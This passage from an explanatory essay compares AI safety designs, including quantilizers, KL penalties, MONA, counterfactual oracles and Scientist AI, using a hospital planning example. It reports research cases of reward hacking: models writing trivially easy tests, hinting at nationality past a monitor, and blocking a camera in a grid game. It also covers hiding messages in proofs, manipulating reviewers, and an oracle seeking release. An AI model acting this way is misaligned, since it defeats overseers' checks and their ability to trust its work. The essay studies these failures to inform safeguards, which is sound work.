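The divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier the generator has made a plan, averaged over the plans it outputs. A 1% quantilizer makes every plan it keeps 100 times likelier, so its divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

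To work it out for best-of-n, give every draft a rank v between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), so that a random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in between. The winner's rank is below v only if all n drafts rank below v, which has probability vⁿ. A draft of rank v has therefore become n × vⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The average logarithm of this is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log v, and for the winner the average of log v is −1/n. So the divergence is

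log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, the formula gives 3.6. If the model can write the same answer twice, the formula is an upper limit, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter limits.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n exploits errors in the score once n is large enough. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), in earlier experiments, true performance first rose with n and then fell. Combining several scoring models reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The paper proposes a pessimistic correction to the scores that doesn't require retraining the scoring model.

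Another remedy, soft best-of-n, chooses randomly among the n candidates, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots. The researchers ran 60 cases ten times each, with 75 candidates and four degrees of softness. No single degree was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. The researchers call the improvement modest.

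These results fit the theory. A ceiling of n limits the damage, but it doesn't make the winning plan good. In the hospital example, the ceiling of 0.1% × n reaches 100% at n = 1,000, so it no longer limits anything.

### Penalties for moving away

Developers can also build the limit into training. They reward the model for its average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base, where β sets how strictly they want it to stay close. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best response to this reward, which is to output each plan with probability proportional to

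γ(x) × exp(s(x)/β),

where s(x) is the plan's score. Suppose β is 5 points of infection reduction. Of two plans that people would write equally often, one that scores 10 points higher comes out about 7 times as often. One that scores 50 points higher comes out about 22,000 times as often. A quantilizer treats all plans well above the cutoff alike, but here a bigger score always buys more probability.

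The KL divergence is also an average, so generators with the same divergence can carry very different risks. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 3.6 and can propose a harmful hospital plan at most 9.5% of the time. Another generator with the same divergence could propose one 62% of the time, by making the harmful plans about 620 times as likely and everything else somewhat less likely. An authority told only the divergence therefore knows much less about its risk than one told the ceiling.

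Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can also fail to make the output any better. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a generator can get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Suppose the chance of an error above t points is 1/t². Errors above 10,000 points then occur once in 100 million drafts. If the generator makes them occur once in 1,000 drafts, its average score rises by at least 10 points, but its divergence is only about 0.01. The other 999 drafts contain the same plans as before, so the score rises while the plans get almost no better. The generator could get the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.0002 by using errors above a million points.

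They proved a similar result for a generator that picks at random from all plans scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors are independent of true value and have much heavier tails, the plans' average true value falls back to the base's average as the threshold rises. The bound on harm from Taylor's theorem still holds, but the search no longer brings any benefit.

A forecast fall in infections can't exceed 100%, so the score is bounded, which rules out this kind of failure. But bounding a score can cause other problems. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading system whose developers capped the losses it counts would have no incentive to keep losses from growing past the cap.

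When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, true value can rise without limit as developers relax the penalty. This result depends heavily on independence. Suppose the forecasts are exact for very good and very bad hospital plans but noisy for mediocre ones. The highest forecasts will then go to mediocre plans whose errors happen to be large and positive, even though no forecast is biased.

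Kwa and colleagues tested two scoring models publicly available in 2024 and found that the scores of random text and ordinary chatbot answers looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but what they found scored only a little higher and was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13. So catastrophic Goodhart probably wasn't happening in those models, though the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. They think real errors are probably not independent of value, in which case the penalty can't fully explain why training with human feedback works as well as it does.

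### Close to an imitation of people

In practice, the base is a model trained to predict people, and its predictions can be wrong. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that a generator can therefore stay close to the model without staying close to the people it predicts. Suppose staff would never falsify a record, but the model can't rule this out and assigns it a probability of one in 1,000. A generator that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the staff, because it sometimes falsifies records and they never do.

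Their main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred. Consider an ideal imitator that considers every rule that could explain the staff's past plans and gives shorter rules more weight. One rule is "write what the staff would write". Another is "write what the staff would write until two outbreaks start on the same night, and from then on do whatever gets the highest score". No such night has occurred, so past plans fit both rules equally well, and the imitator gives the first rule more weight only because it is shorter.

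If the extra clause takes 20 bits to write down, the second rule keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first. To follow the second rule for its whole working life, a generator needs to diverge from the imitator by at most 20 bits in total, or about 14 on the scale used above. If developers allow a divergence of 0.5 for every weekly instruction, they allow 26 over a year, which is more than the generator needs to follow the second rule.

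More training data hardly helps. It rules out the simplest clauses, because more kinds of events have already occurred, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem assumes an ideal imitator, and it shows that near-optimal behaviour fits within the limit, not that training will find it. To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model for reward while penalizing its divergence from Mixtral, a strong open model at the time. Mixtral rarely gave simple behaviours a very low probability, so the trained model could adopt them with little penalty, and it did. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

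They don't think a different measure of distance would solve the problem. Total variation, for example, adds up differences in probability, so a plan whose probability rises from zero to 1% adds only about 0.01 to the distance, however terrible the plan is. They instead propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it isn't sure what that person would do. This changes the rule from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". On the night of the two outbreaks, such an imitator would ask the infection nurse how she would continue. The method has good theoretical guarantees, but nobody can run it exactly, and they had no way to test it.

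A quantilizer with a fairly large q is less exposed to this problem. If the imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of proposing a harmful plan, a 1% quantilizer has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. But the upper limit on the total chance of harm grows with repeated use, as it does for the weekly instructions.

### When people's own plans go wrong

All these limits are multiples of the harm already in the base. If 1% of the staff's plans were harmful instead of 0.1%, a 1% quantilizer would guarantee nothing. If p is the share of harmful plans in the base and r is the highest risk the authority will accept, q must be at least p/r. For example, if the authority accepts a risk of one in a million and people write a harmful plan once in ten billion times, q must be at least 0.01%.

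Carey answers that teachers may forget to mention a mistake, but they shouldn't often make it themselves. The authority could help by building the base from the plans of hospitals with good safety records and removing any that later went wrong. This works for harms common enough to have shown up, but it can't remove an unrecognized harm that is present in most hospitals' plans.

Ordinary plans can also have enormous effects that happen to cancel out. Suppose one hospital plan in 1,000 unexpectedly saves 1,000 lives and another one in 1,000 unexpectedly kills 1,000 people. Across all the plans people write, these effects average to zero. A 1% quantilizer could keep all of the harmful plans and none of the helpful ones, for an average loss of 100 lives per plan. Taylor's theorem permits this because its measure of harm leaves out benefits. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that quantilizers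 do badly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad. This seems a minor worry for a ward plan, but it could be serious for a plan that would change the world.

### One plan after another

Even if each accepted plan has a 1.2% chance of being harmful, an authority that accepts 100 plans has about a 71% chance of carrying out at least one harmful one.

A worse problem arises when plans build on each other. Suppose the generator writes a year's plan as 12 monthly instructions and quantilizes each at q = 50%. No instruction is more than twice as likely as it would be if people wrote it, but a particular sequence of 12 can be 2¹², or 4,096, times as likely. The instructions could move the infection records into one office a few forms at a time, and each month's share would look like routine administration.

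The authority could avoid this by having the generator draft full-year plans and quantilizing once. The ceiling of 1/q would then apply to the year as a whole. But the authority would have to settle all 12 instructions in advance, or at least a rule for choosing them, so this approach suits a finished plan much better than a system that reacts to fresh data every Monday.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead assumes that the harms from successive decisions are independent. Under that assumption, there is an efficient way to compute how to quantilize over a long series of decisions. The assumption is reasonable if each month's harm is a separate accident, such as a badly chosen drug. It fails for the records office, where the harm comes only from the combination of decisions.

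### Writing like a person without thinking like one

Bensinger's point that a system can predict people without being like them applies to the base model too. In his essay for MIRI, he expects a very capable imitator to be a complicated, alien process that is good at imitation and potentially at many other tasks. He thinks human plans are different because the brain has a lot of specific machinery, which a system doesn't acquire just by being raised or trained like a human. Developers would have to reproduce that machinery in detail or find another way to make the system safe. He wasn't sure that systems like GPT could ever manage a task as hard as brain emulation, but thought that any that did would have this problem.

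Taylor's theorem is a partial reply, since it doesn't depend on how the base model works. If the model works nothing like a human mind but writes harmful plans as rarely as the staff do, the guarantee is the same. So the authority needs to know how often the model writes harmful plans, which it can try to measure.

Measuring the rate of harmful drafts gets harder as the acceptable risk shrinks. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%, the authority has to check about 3,000 drafts and find no harm. For a 1% quantilizer to have a risk of at most 1%, the rate has to be below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 clean drafts. A risk of one in a million would take 300 million. The checkers also have to recognize harm when they see it, and a model with goals of its own might behave well only while people are checking.

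Bensinger's objection is therefore strong for new tasks but weak for tasks like those people have already done. He made the same point when he wrote that almost everything we want from an AI doing novel science lies outside its training. Cohen and colleagues' theorem formalizes this worry, since their imitator is also least constrained where there are no human examples.

### Plans nobody would write

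Staying close to human plans rules out some good ones. If people would never write a plan, γ(x) is zero, and neither a quantilizer nor best-of-n can output it. If they would write it once in a trillion tries, a 1% quantilizer outputs it at most once in ten billion. To make such a plan likely, q would have to be around one in a trillion, and the guarantee would then be useless unless harmful plans were even rarer.

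Arbital similarly objects that if a good future is very unlikely as things stand, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of it, because reaching it would mean narrowing down the future more than q allows. Carey thinks projects to imitate human reasoning can basically only produce minds that think faster than people, not better.

A new plan can be one that people would occasionally write, though. Staff who have never combined single rooms, earlier catheter removal and a new cleaning rota might write that combination once in 5,000 attempts, and the score can be used to select it. Such plans might still be too weak to matter for the most ambitious tasks.

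### Aiming for enough

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have proposed that AI systems not maximize at all. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the user states an aspiration, a range that the expected result should fall into. At each step, the system works out the lowest and highest expected results it could still reach after each possible action. It then picks an action and adjusts the range to fit what is reachable from there. It can also mix options. If one plan would cut infections by 30% and another by 60%, choosing the first a third of the time and the second otherwise would cut them by 50% on average.

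The aspiration-based approach sets an upper limit as well as a minimum, unlike a rule that accepts anything above a minimum. It also differs from quantilization, because a quantilizer may output any plan above its cutoff, including the most extreme. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, which describes the wider project, calls the approach largely complementary to quantilization.

A plan can reach a moderate goal by extreme means. For example, a hospital can cut its infections by exactly 50% by turning away just enough of the sickest patients. To prevent this, someone has to think of including other things in the aspiration, such as how many patients the hospital treats. Arbital also notes that a system whose only goal is to make one pink car may still go to extreme lengths to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. The user can avoid this by asking for a 95% chance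 of success rather than the highest possible one.

An aspiration can also involve a lot of selection without anyone noticing. Under the bell curve of forecasts used above, only about 1,350 of the million hospital drafts have a forecast fall of between 45% and 55%. Picking at random from those can make a harmful plan up to 740 times as likely as it is in the base, so the guarantee is much weaker than a 1% quantilizer's. If the authority asked for between 35% and 45% instead, about 157,000 drafts would qualify, and the risk before any review would be at most 0.64%.

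## Changing what the search is rewarded for

A quantilizer makes a search safer by weakening it, so it rarely finds plans that people would hardly ever write. Several other designs keep the search strong but change what earns a high score, what kind of answer the system can give, or how many separate systems share the work.

### The argument from chess

A chess program can beat every human player without endangering anyone. It doesn't resist being switched off, although it can't win a game once it is off. In the formula from the hospital example, s(r(x)), x is now a move, r(x) is the resulting board position, and s measures how good that position is. r(x) doesn't include the program's power supply or the opponent's private life, so no move can score well by affecting them.

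Some optimists about AI research extend this argument to science. Developers could score a theory on how well it explains a fixed set of measurements, or a proof on whether each step is valid. The search could then be very strong, because nothing that happens after somebody reads the answer would affect the score. The usual reply is that a system that can do original research in biology, unlike a chess program, has information about laboratories, money and computers, and that training it on hard problems might teach it to pursue outcomes in the world, as Barnett and Gillen expect.

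The argument from chess partly applies to plans, even though plans are meant to affect the world. To rank hospital plans, the generator has to forecast what will happen on the wards. But a plan can have effects because people carry it out or because people read it. An introduction that flatters the medical director makes her more likely to accept the plan, but it doesn't reduce infections. If the generator scores each plan on what would happen if staff carried it out, the flattery doesn't raise the score. This scoring offers some protection against a generator that manipulates its reviewer, but none against a plan that turns away the sickest patients, because that plan really would lower the infection count.

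Developers can lose even this protection by accident. If they train the generator on infection counts from hospitals that received its plans, they will reward flattery that gets an effective plan adopted.

### Approval one step at a time

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train AI systems for long tasks, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to the most total reward. If a system sends the hospital instructions every Monday, the instructions it sends in January would get credit for results the following December. The system could learn to move the infection records into one office a few forms at a time, because those small steps lead to reward at the end.

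Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to remove this incentive, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA). After each action the system takes, an overseer immediately rates how useful that action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model that stands in for one. Developers train the system to increase this rating plus any immediate reward from the action. Nothing that happens later changes the reward for that action.

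Suppose moving a batch of forms loses the system 1 point for effort now and earns it 20 points in December, when the new office redefines an infection. Ordinary training credits the move with 19 points, so the system learns to make it. Under MONA, the move earns −1 plus the overseer's approval. If the overseer sees no use in the move, the system learns not to make it, and nobody has to work out what it was for. But if the overseer thinks central records are good administration and awards 3 points, the system learns to move the forms.

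Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward if it passed them. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

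In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. Under MONA, nationality didn't affect the model's decisions, and it did about as well as it could without that information.

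The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid game where the system should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01. A system that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn at least 1.5 points, even if it uses all 50 allowed moves. The intended solution earns less than 1 point. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data Farquhar and colleagues released, the system cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after training with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

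But approval was unusually easy to get right in this game, because it came from a policy that already solved the task properly. Heath replaced that policy with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. His best run still produced no cheating, but the system did what he wanted only 11.9% of the time. He used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. A system that mostly fails at its task has few chances to cheat, so this pilot can't show whether learned approval is safe.

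MONA also stops working if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a second, fixed model's decision about the rewritten application. The first model learned to hint at nationality to the second, and the cheating returned. The hospital's medical director can therefore use a trial on two wards to reject a plan, but developers should be wary of feeding the results of such trials into the generator's reward.

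The method doesn't help when a single action is enough to cheat. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that simply printed the answers its tests expected. A complete twelve-step hospital plan is also a single output, so training for approval still rewards a generator for making the whole plan look better than it is. MONA helps more with a system that sends instructions every Monday, provided the director can judge each one. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than overseers can evaluate accurately. They also admit that training can leave a system with goals that don't come from the reward, and that it may then cheat even when cheating isn't rewarded.

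The drawback is that the system won't learn good strategies that nobody understands. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant, so an overseer probably wouldn't have approved it.

### Answers that a machine can check

If a program can check the answer, nobody has to understand how the search found it. Formal proofs are the clearest case:

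1. A person writes the statement to be proved in a precise formal language.
2. An AI system searches for a proof, by whatever means it likes.
3. A much simpler program checks that every line of the proof follows from earlier lines or from accepted assumptions.
4. The person reads the original statement and the checker's verdict.

As long as the checker has no faults, it will reject a false proof, however persuasive, whether the proof came from a pure search or from a planner with its own goals. A stronger search doesn't change this, because trying more candidates can't make an invalid step valid.

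The person still has to write the right statement. GenProg, the program-repair system that returned an empty list, met the requirement that its output be sorted. A better requirement is that the output contain the same numbers as the input, in sorted order. That is a complete requirement for sorting, but nobody knows how to write a complete one for "leaves patients better off".

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes how much this varies between fields. In mathematics and program search, checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, and systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

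A hospital plan has parts of both kinds. A program can check in seconds that a staff rota covers every ward, that no nurse works more than 48 hours a week, and that the plan doesn't assign any room that is already full. It can't check that infections will halve. The authority could ask for a proof that infections halve in a mathematical model of the hospital, but someone would still have to check the model. If the model leaves out insurers, the proof won't show what they might do with a list of patients.

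A correct answer can also contain information the person didn't ask for. If a proof has 300 places where either of two symbols would work, whoever writes it can hide a 300-bit message in those choices. Someone worried about this can delete the proof after checking it and keep only the verdict. The hospital can't do the same with a plan, because its staff need to read the plan to carry it out.

### A forecaster that earns nothing when people listen

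A forecast can change the event it describes. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke designed an oracle that gains nothing from such changes. The oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from confinement.

Suppose the medical director asks how many infections the hospital will have next winter. In one case out of 100, chosen at random, an automated system hides the answer from everyone, waits until spring and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In the other 99 cases, it switches the oracle off with no reward and only then shows the director the answer. The oracle doesn't know in advance which case it is in. Its reward is

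I × (−(F − o)²),

where o is the forecast, F is the true number, and I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise. The best forecast is the average number of infections to expect when nobody reads the forecast. An answer that manipulates the director earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward in the cases where she reads it.

This is especially useful for warnings, because a successful warning can lead people to prevent what it forecasts. If the oracle forecasts 400 infections and the director then prevents 150 of them, the forecast was useful even though it turned out wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about forecasts of future risks, and proposes a variant in which the system only imagines that nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram to show that the incentive disappears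 because the state of the real world no longer affects the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 invented companies, using a small neural network as the oracle. If people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast figure. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the oracle should forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for being right after publication would instead forecast 10.5, the only figure that comes true when people read it. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn if nobody read the forecast. It was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment tests the scoring rule but not the safety of a capable oracle.

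The design doesn't extend easily to plans. To score an unread answer about whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment. To score an unread plan the same way, an automated system would have to get the hospital to carry out the plan without human review, and the reward would depend on what the plan did.

The authority could instead ask the system to predict the plan its infection committee will have written by the end of the year. When the system hides its answer, the committee spends the year writing a plan, and the system compares that plan with its prediction. Otherwise, the director gets the predicted plan on the first day. This saves a year, but the plan is only as good and as safe as one the committee would write. The committee mustn't consult a second oracle during that year. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the first oracle would take the second one's influence into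 account, so its answer would no longer describe a world without oracles.

Their other design allows the oracle to choose only from a short list of answers that people think are safe. Suppose hospital staff write 32 plans, and each has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Even an oracle that always picks a harmful plan when the list contains one would then have only about a 3% chance of doing so. With 1,024 plans, the chance rises to 64%. A shorter list is safer because it gives the oracle fewer options, but this also limits how much the oracle can help.

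### Separate systems for separate jobs

Karnofsky's planning tool was a single program, and the medical director had to rely on it for both the plan and the forecast. Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposed splitting up the work. In a hospital, it might go like this:

1. The authority gives its goal, budget and deadline to several AI models, which write many different plans.
2. Other models criticize the plans and forecast their results.
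3. People choose a plan with the help of these reports.
4. Different systems and staff carry it out in small steps.
5. Independent monitors check the results, and people revise the plan.

Nobody uses most of the plans. If a planner tried to stay in use by adding a step that made the hospital depend on it, the step would have to get past critics that gain nothing from it, and then another system would have to carry it out. Drexler adds that plans have to be clear enough for others to act on, and that people have good reason to reject badly explained ones.

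As with human reviewers, extra critics help only if they don't all miss the same harms. Drexler points out that he is describing roles, and that one very capable model could fill several. An authority that used one model this way would save money but lose much of the protection.

Critics also lose their value if developers train the planners to get past them. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The critics' vetoes, like the director's rejections, are best kept out of the planners' training.

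Sceptics argue that even when the work is divided, a task that needs very general intelligence requires some part of the arrangement to supply it, and that part could have goals of its own. One commenter on Drexler's proposal answered that a deceptive system would run a serious risk. If 10 or 20 other systems gave a different answer, the disagreement would stay in the records, and people could stop using the system once they caught it. This would deter a system that expects the others to be honest, but not one that can predict they will also choose to deceive.

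Another commenter thought that even mostly well-behaved parts could add up to a badly behaved whole, because every part does better with a bigger budget. The same commenter wondered how the model differs from an organization that uses AI tools. Drexler says that people often use AI this way already, and he argues for extending the practice but doesn't offer an experiment. At the software company, human reviews fell as AI proposals multiplied. This suggests the practice could go wrong if the people who are supposed to choose run out of time.

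### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which is meant to have no goals even when it is extremely capable. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. People could use the system for research or to check the actions that other AI systems propose.

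The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarized the idea as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" Most text records what people claimed, and a system that imitates the text may also imitate those people's goals. So developers would first rewrite a sentence such as "the new disinfectant works" as "the manufacturer wrote that the new disinfectant works". The system then has to explain why the manufacturer wrote that. One possible explanation is that the disinfectant works, and the system estimates the probability of that separately from the probability that somebody would say it.

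In the SmartVault example, this would mean asking whether the diamond is in the room instead of what a person watching the camera would believe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, acknowledge that their design only partly solves that problem, because the system could have beliefs it can't express in words.

The 2026 paper sets out the safety argument in more detail. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. Before releasing an answer, separate human-readable code uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of some specified harm, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

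Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. This limit resembles the one for a quantilizer, which makes harmful plans at most 1/q times as common as they are among the plans people write. Developers choose q, but nobody chooses C or knows its value.

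They argue that R is tiny because a predictor would have to give many false answers that fit together to cause a major disaster. If that took 40 false answers, and a predictor had an independent one-in-two chance of giving each, only about one predictor in a trillion would give them all. But a single false belief could produce all 40. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it has no direct reason to favour dangerous ones. Both claims are plausible, but the theorem depends on them and doesn't prove them.

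Critics doubt that a strong predictor would stay free of goals. The forum writer raymond d argued that a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to lasting goals could arise wherever its picture of the world differs from reality. The 2025 paper proposes asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. In a discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant objected that developers make predictors by fitting them to past data, not by confining an agent and asking it for forecasts. The reply was that the model that fits the data best may itself pursue outcomes, because models that do so are more general. Barnett and Gillen raise the same worry, which the theorem answers only if C is small.

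Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero presented the safety argument in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (July 2026). In September, Canada promised the project 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany promised 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The 2026 paper gives requirements for rewriting the training data but not a finished method.

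### Asking the predictor for a plan

Readers of the 2025 paper disagreed about whether a predictor becomes dangerous once people act on its answers. One argued that it doesn't, because an honest predictor gives the same answer whatever you plan to do with it, whereas a worrying agent would adjust its answer to your plans to get the result it wants. Another pointed out that people would use the predictor in very direct ways, for example by asking what code to put in a robot and then installing that code.

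A predictor that optimizes only for accuracy has no room to steer the director when a question has one correct answer, such as "Will this plan halve infections?" But "Which plan will halve infections?" may have thousands of correct answers, some of them terrible, so something other than accuracy must determine which one the predictor gives.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) discusses a similar problem with forecasts that affect what they describe. If the predictor announces a shortage of masks, staff may hoard them and cause one. If it announces that there will be enough, staff may not hoard them, and the supply may last. When either forecast would come true if announced, choosing between them means choosing what happens. In Scientist AI, the separate code makes this choice and must follow rules that people wrote in advance.

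The safest way to use the predictor is to check plans that hospital staff have written. The director could ask how likely a plan is to halve infections, to leave patients without treatment or to let insurers see the patient list. She would still have to think to ask about insurers, but she could expect an honest answer.

If the authority instead has software write a million plans, runs the predictor on each and shows the director the ten with the best forecasts, it has rebuilt the generator it started with. Even if every forecast is honest, turning away the sick would still raise a plan's score. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover systems that pursue goals with the predictor's help.

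Even so, the predictor could make such a search much safer by vetoing plans. Originally, 1,000 of the million plans were harmful, and five of those made the list of ten. If the predictor vetoed 99% of the harmful plans, whatever their score, only ten harmful plans would remain. Each would still have roughly a 5 in 1,000 chance of making the list, so the chance that a plan picked at random from the list is harmful would fall from 50% to about 0.5%.

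That figure assumes that the predictor's mistakes about harm are unrelated to a plan's score. But the same predictor both forecasts infections and estimates harm. Suppose it wrongly predicts that other hospitals will treat any patients this one turns away. Plans that turn patients away would then pass the veto and rank near the top. If the ten harmful plans it missed were all of this kind, they could fill the list.

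## Whether a plan can be useful enough and still safe to choose

Most of the safeguards so far give up some useful plans, such as those that people would rarely write or wouldn't see the point of. The health authority can accept this, because it only needs an ordinary plan that works. But some pessimists have in mind a task that they think no ordinary plan could accomplish.

In a November 2021 discussion with Shah, Yudkowsky argued, in effect, that plans strong enough to save the world are dangerous even in human hands, while a system that produces weaker plans is practically useless. He compared asking for a system weak enough to be safe that could still save the world to asking for "nonwet water".

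An AI's plans become useful enough at one level of capability and too dangerous for people to choose from at another. If the useful level is lower, developers can avoid the dilemma by stopping between the two. Shah argues that it takes more intelligence to cause extinction through people, which would make the dangerous level higher. The useful level would be lower if people needed less from the AI.

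Soares reached the same dilemma from his point that plans for messy tasks tend to rely on a reasoning system while they run. People would then have to make that system safe, while an oracle that found no plan would be useless. He thought a cure for cancer might be an exception, because an enormous amount of fast trial and error could perhaps find one, but he knew of no world-saving act that looked as easy.

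### Why the plan would have to save the world

In his September 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky explained why he set the useful level so high. As Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed it, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Once developers can build AGI and scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels, only a few of them will have it for somewhere between three months and two years, and that is the best case.
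2. After that, so many others will have it that somebody will destroy the world by making it more intelligent.
3. So one of the first developers has to use its own AGI to prevent this, which is the "pivotal act" that Shah also had in mind.
4. People can't do it without AGI, because Yudkowsky knows of no such act that they could carry out today.

His usual example is building tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. He uses it to indicate how powerful the act would have to be and doesn't intend anyone to do it. He had an easier act in mind but didn't name it.

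On this reasoning, a plan that cures cancer isn't useful enough, because somebody could still build the fatal system the following year. Ngo suggested that an AI could do enough by making progress on AI safety faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be even more dangerous than designing tiny machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo thought such work might be safer because it consists of solving intellectual problems. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, however its programmers describe the problem.

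The dilemma is much less severe for anyone who expects people to avoid the riskiest uses of AI. Shah expected some coordination to do this, and he described Ngo as more hopeful about it than Yudkowsky. If safety researchers would need 20 years to solve the problem by themselves but have only two, AI has to make them ten times as fast. If developers agree to wait and the researchers get ten years, AI only has to double their speed. An AI that suggests experiments and checks proofs might manage that without writing a plan that could change the world on its own.

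Someone who rejects the second step and doubts that one careless developer could destroy the world has even less need for a pivotal act. For them, a system that safely proposes better hospital plans is already worth having.

### From chess to the galaxy

Ngo had another reply, which doesn't depend on how much time people have. In the comments on *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, he took Wentworth's argument that most working plans for curing cancer gather resources in harmful ways, and replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks. The wording fits all of them equally well, but he didn't think the argument did:

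| Task | Does the argument hold, according to Ngo? |
|---|---|
| Beat a grandmaster at chess | Clearly not |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely not |
| Prove the Riemann hypothesis | He guesses not |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| Cure cancer | Open |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| Take over the USA | Open |
| Solve the problem of making AI safe | Open |
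| Take over the galaxy | He concedes it |

The argument fails for chess, so its form alone can't show that it holds for curing cancer. Its defenders have to explain what changes between the two. Ngo pointed out that people are bad at many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why simple programs can beat them at chess, and asked why the same couldn't be true of curing cancer. He also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's line falls between what most people can do and what Einstein could do.

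One commenter answered that safety mostly depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. A safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, whereas founding a company is hard and also involves customers, rivals and governments. Ngo thought this made sense, but that it didn't explain why the danger should start at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

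Another commenter looked at what the system can output. Developers can restrict a chess program to legal moves and a theorem prover to proofs, and it is easy to confirm that no legal move causes a catastrophe. Nobody can confirm that for a plan to found a company. This answer at least gives a usable test, which is whether people can check an output without carrying it out. In the cancer task, a specialized program that picks molecules from a fixed list could pass this test, but a general AI that plans the whole research programme would not.

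The poem is a borderline case because its quality depends on what readers think, and persuading people to rave about a mediocre poem might be easier than writing a great one.

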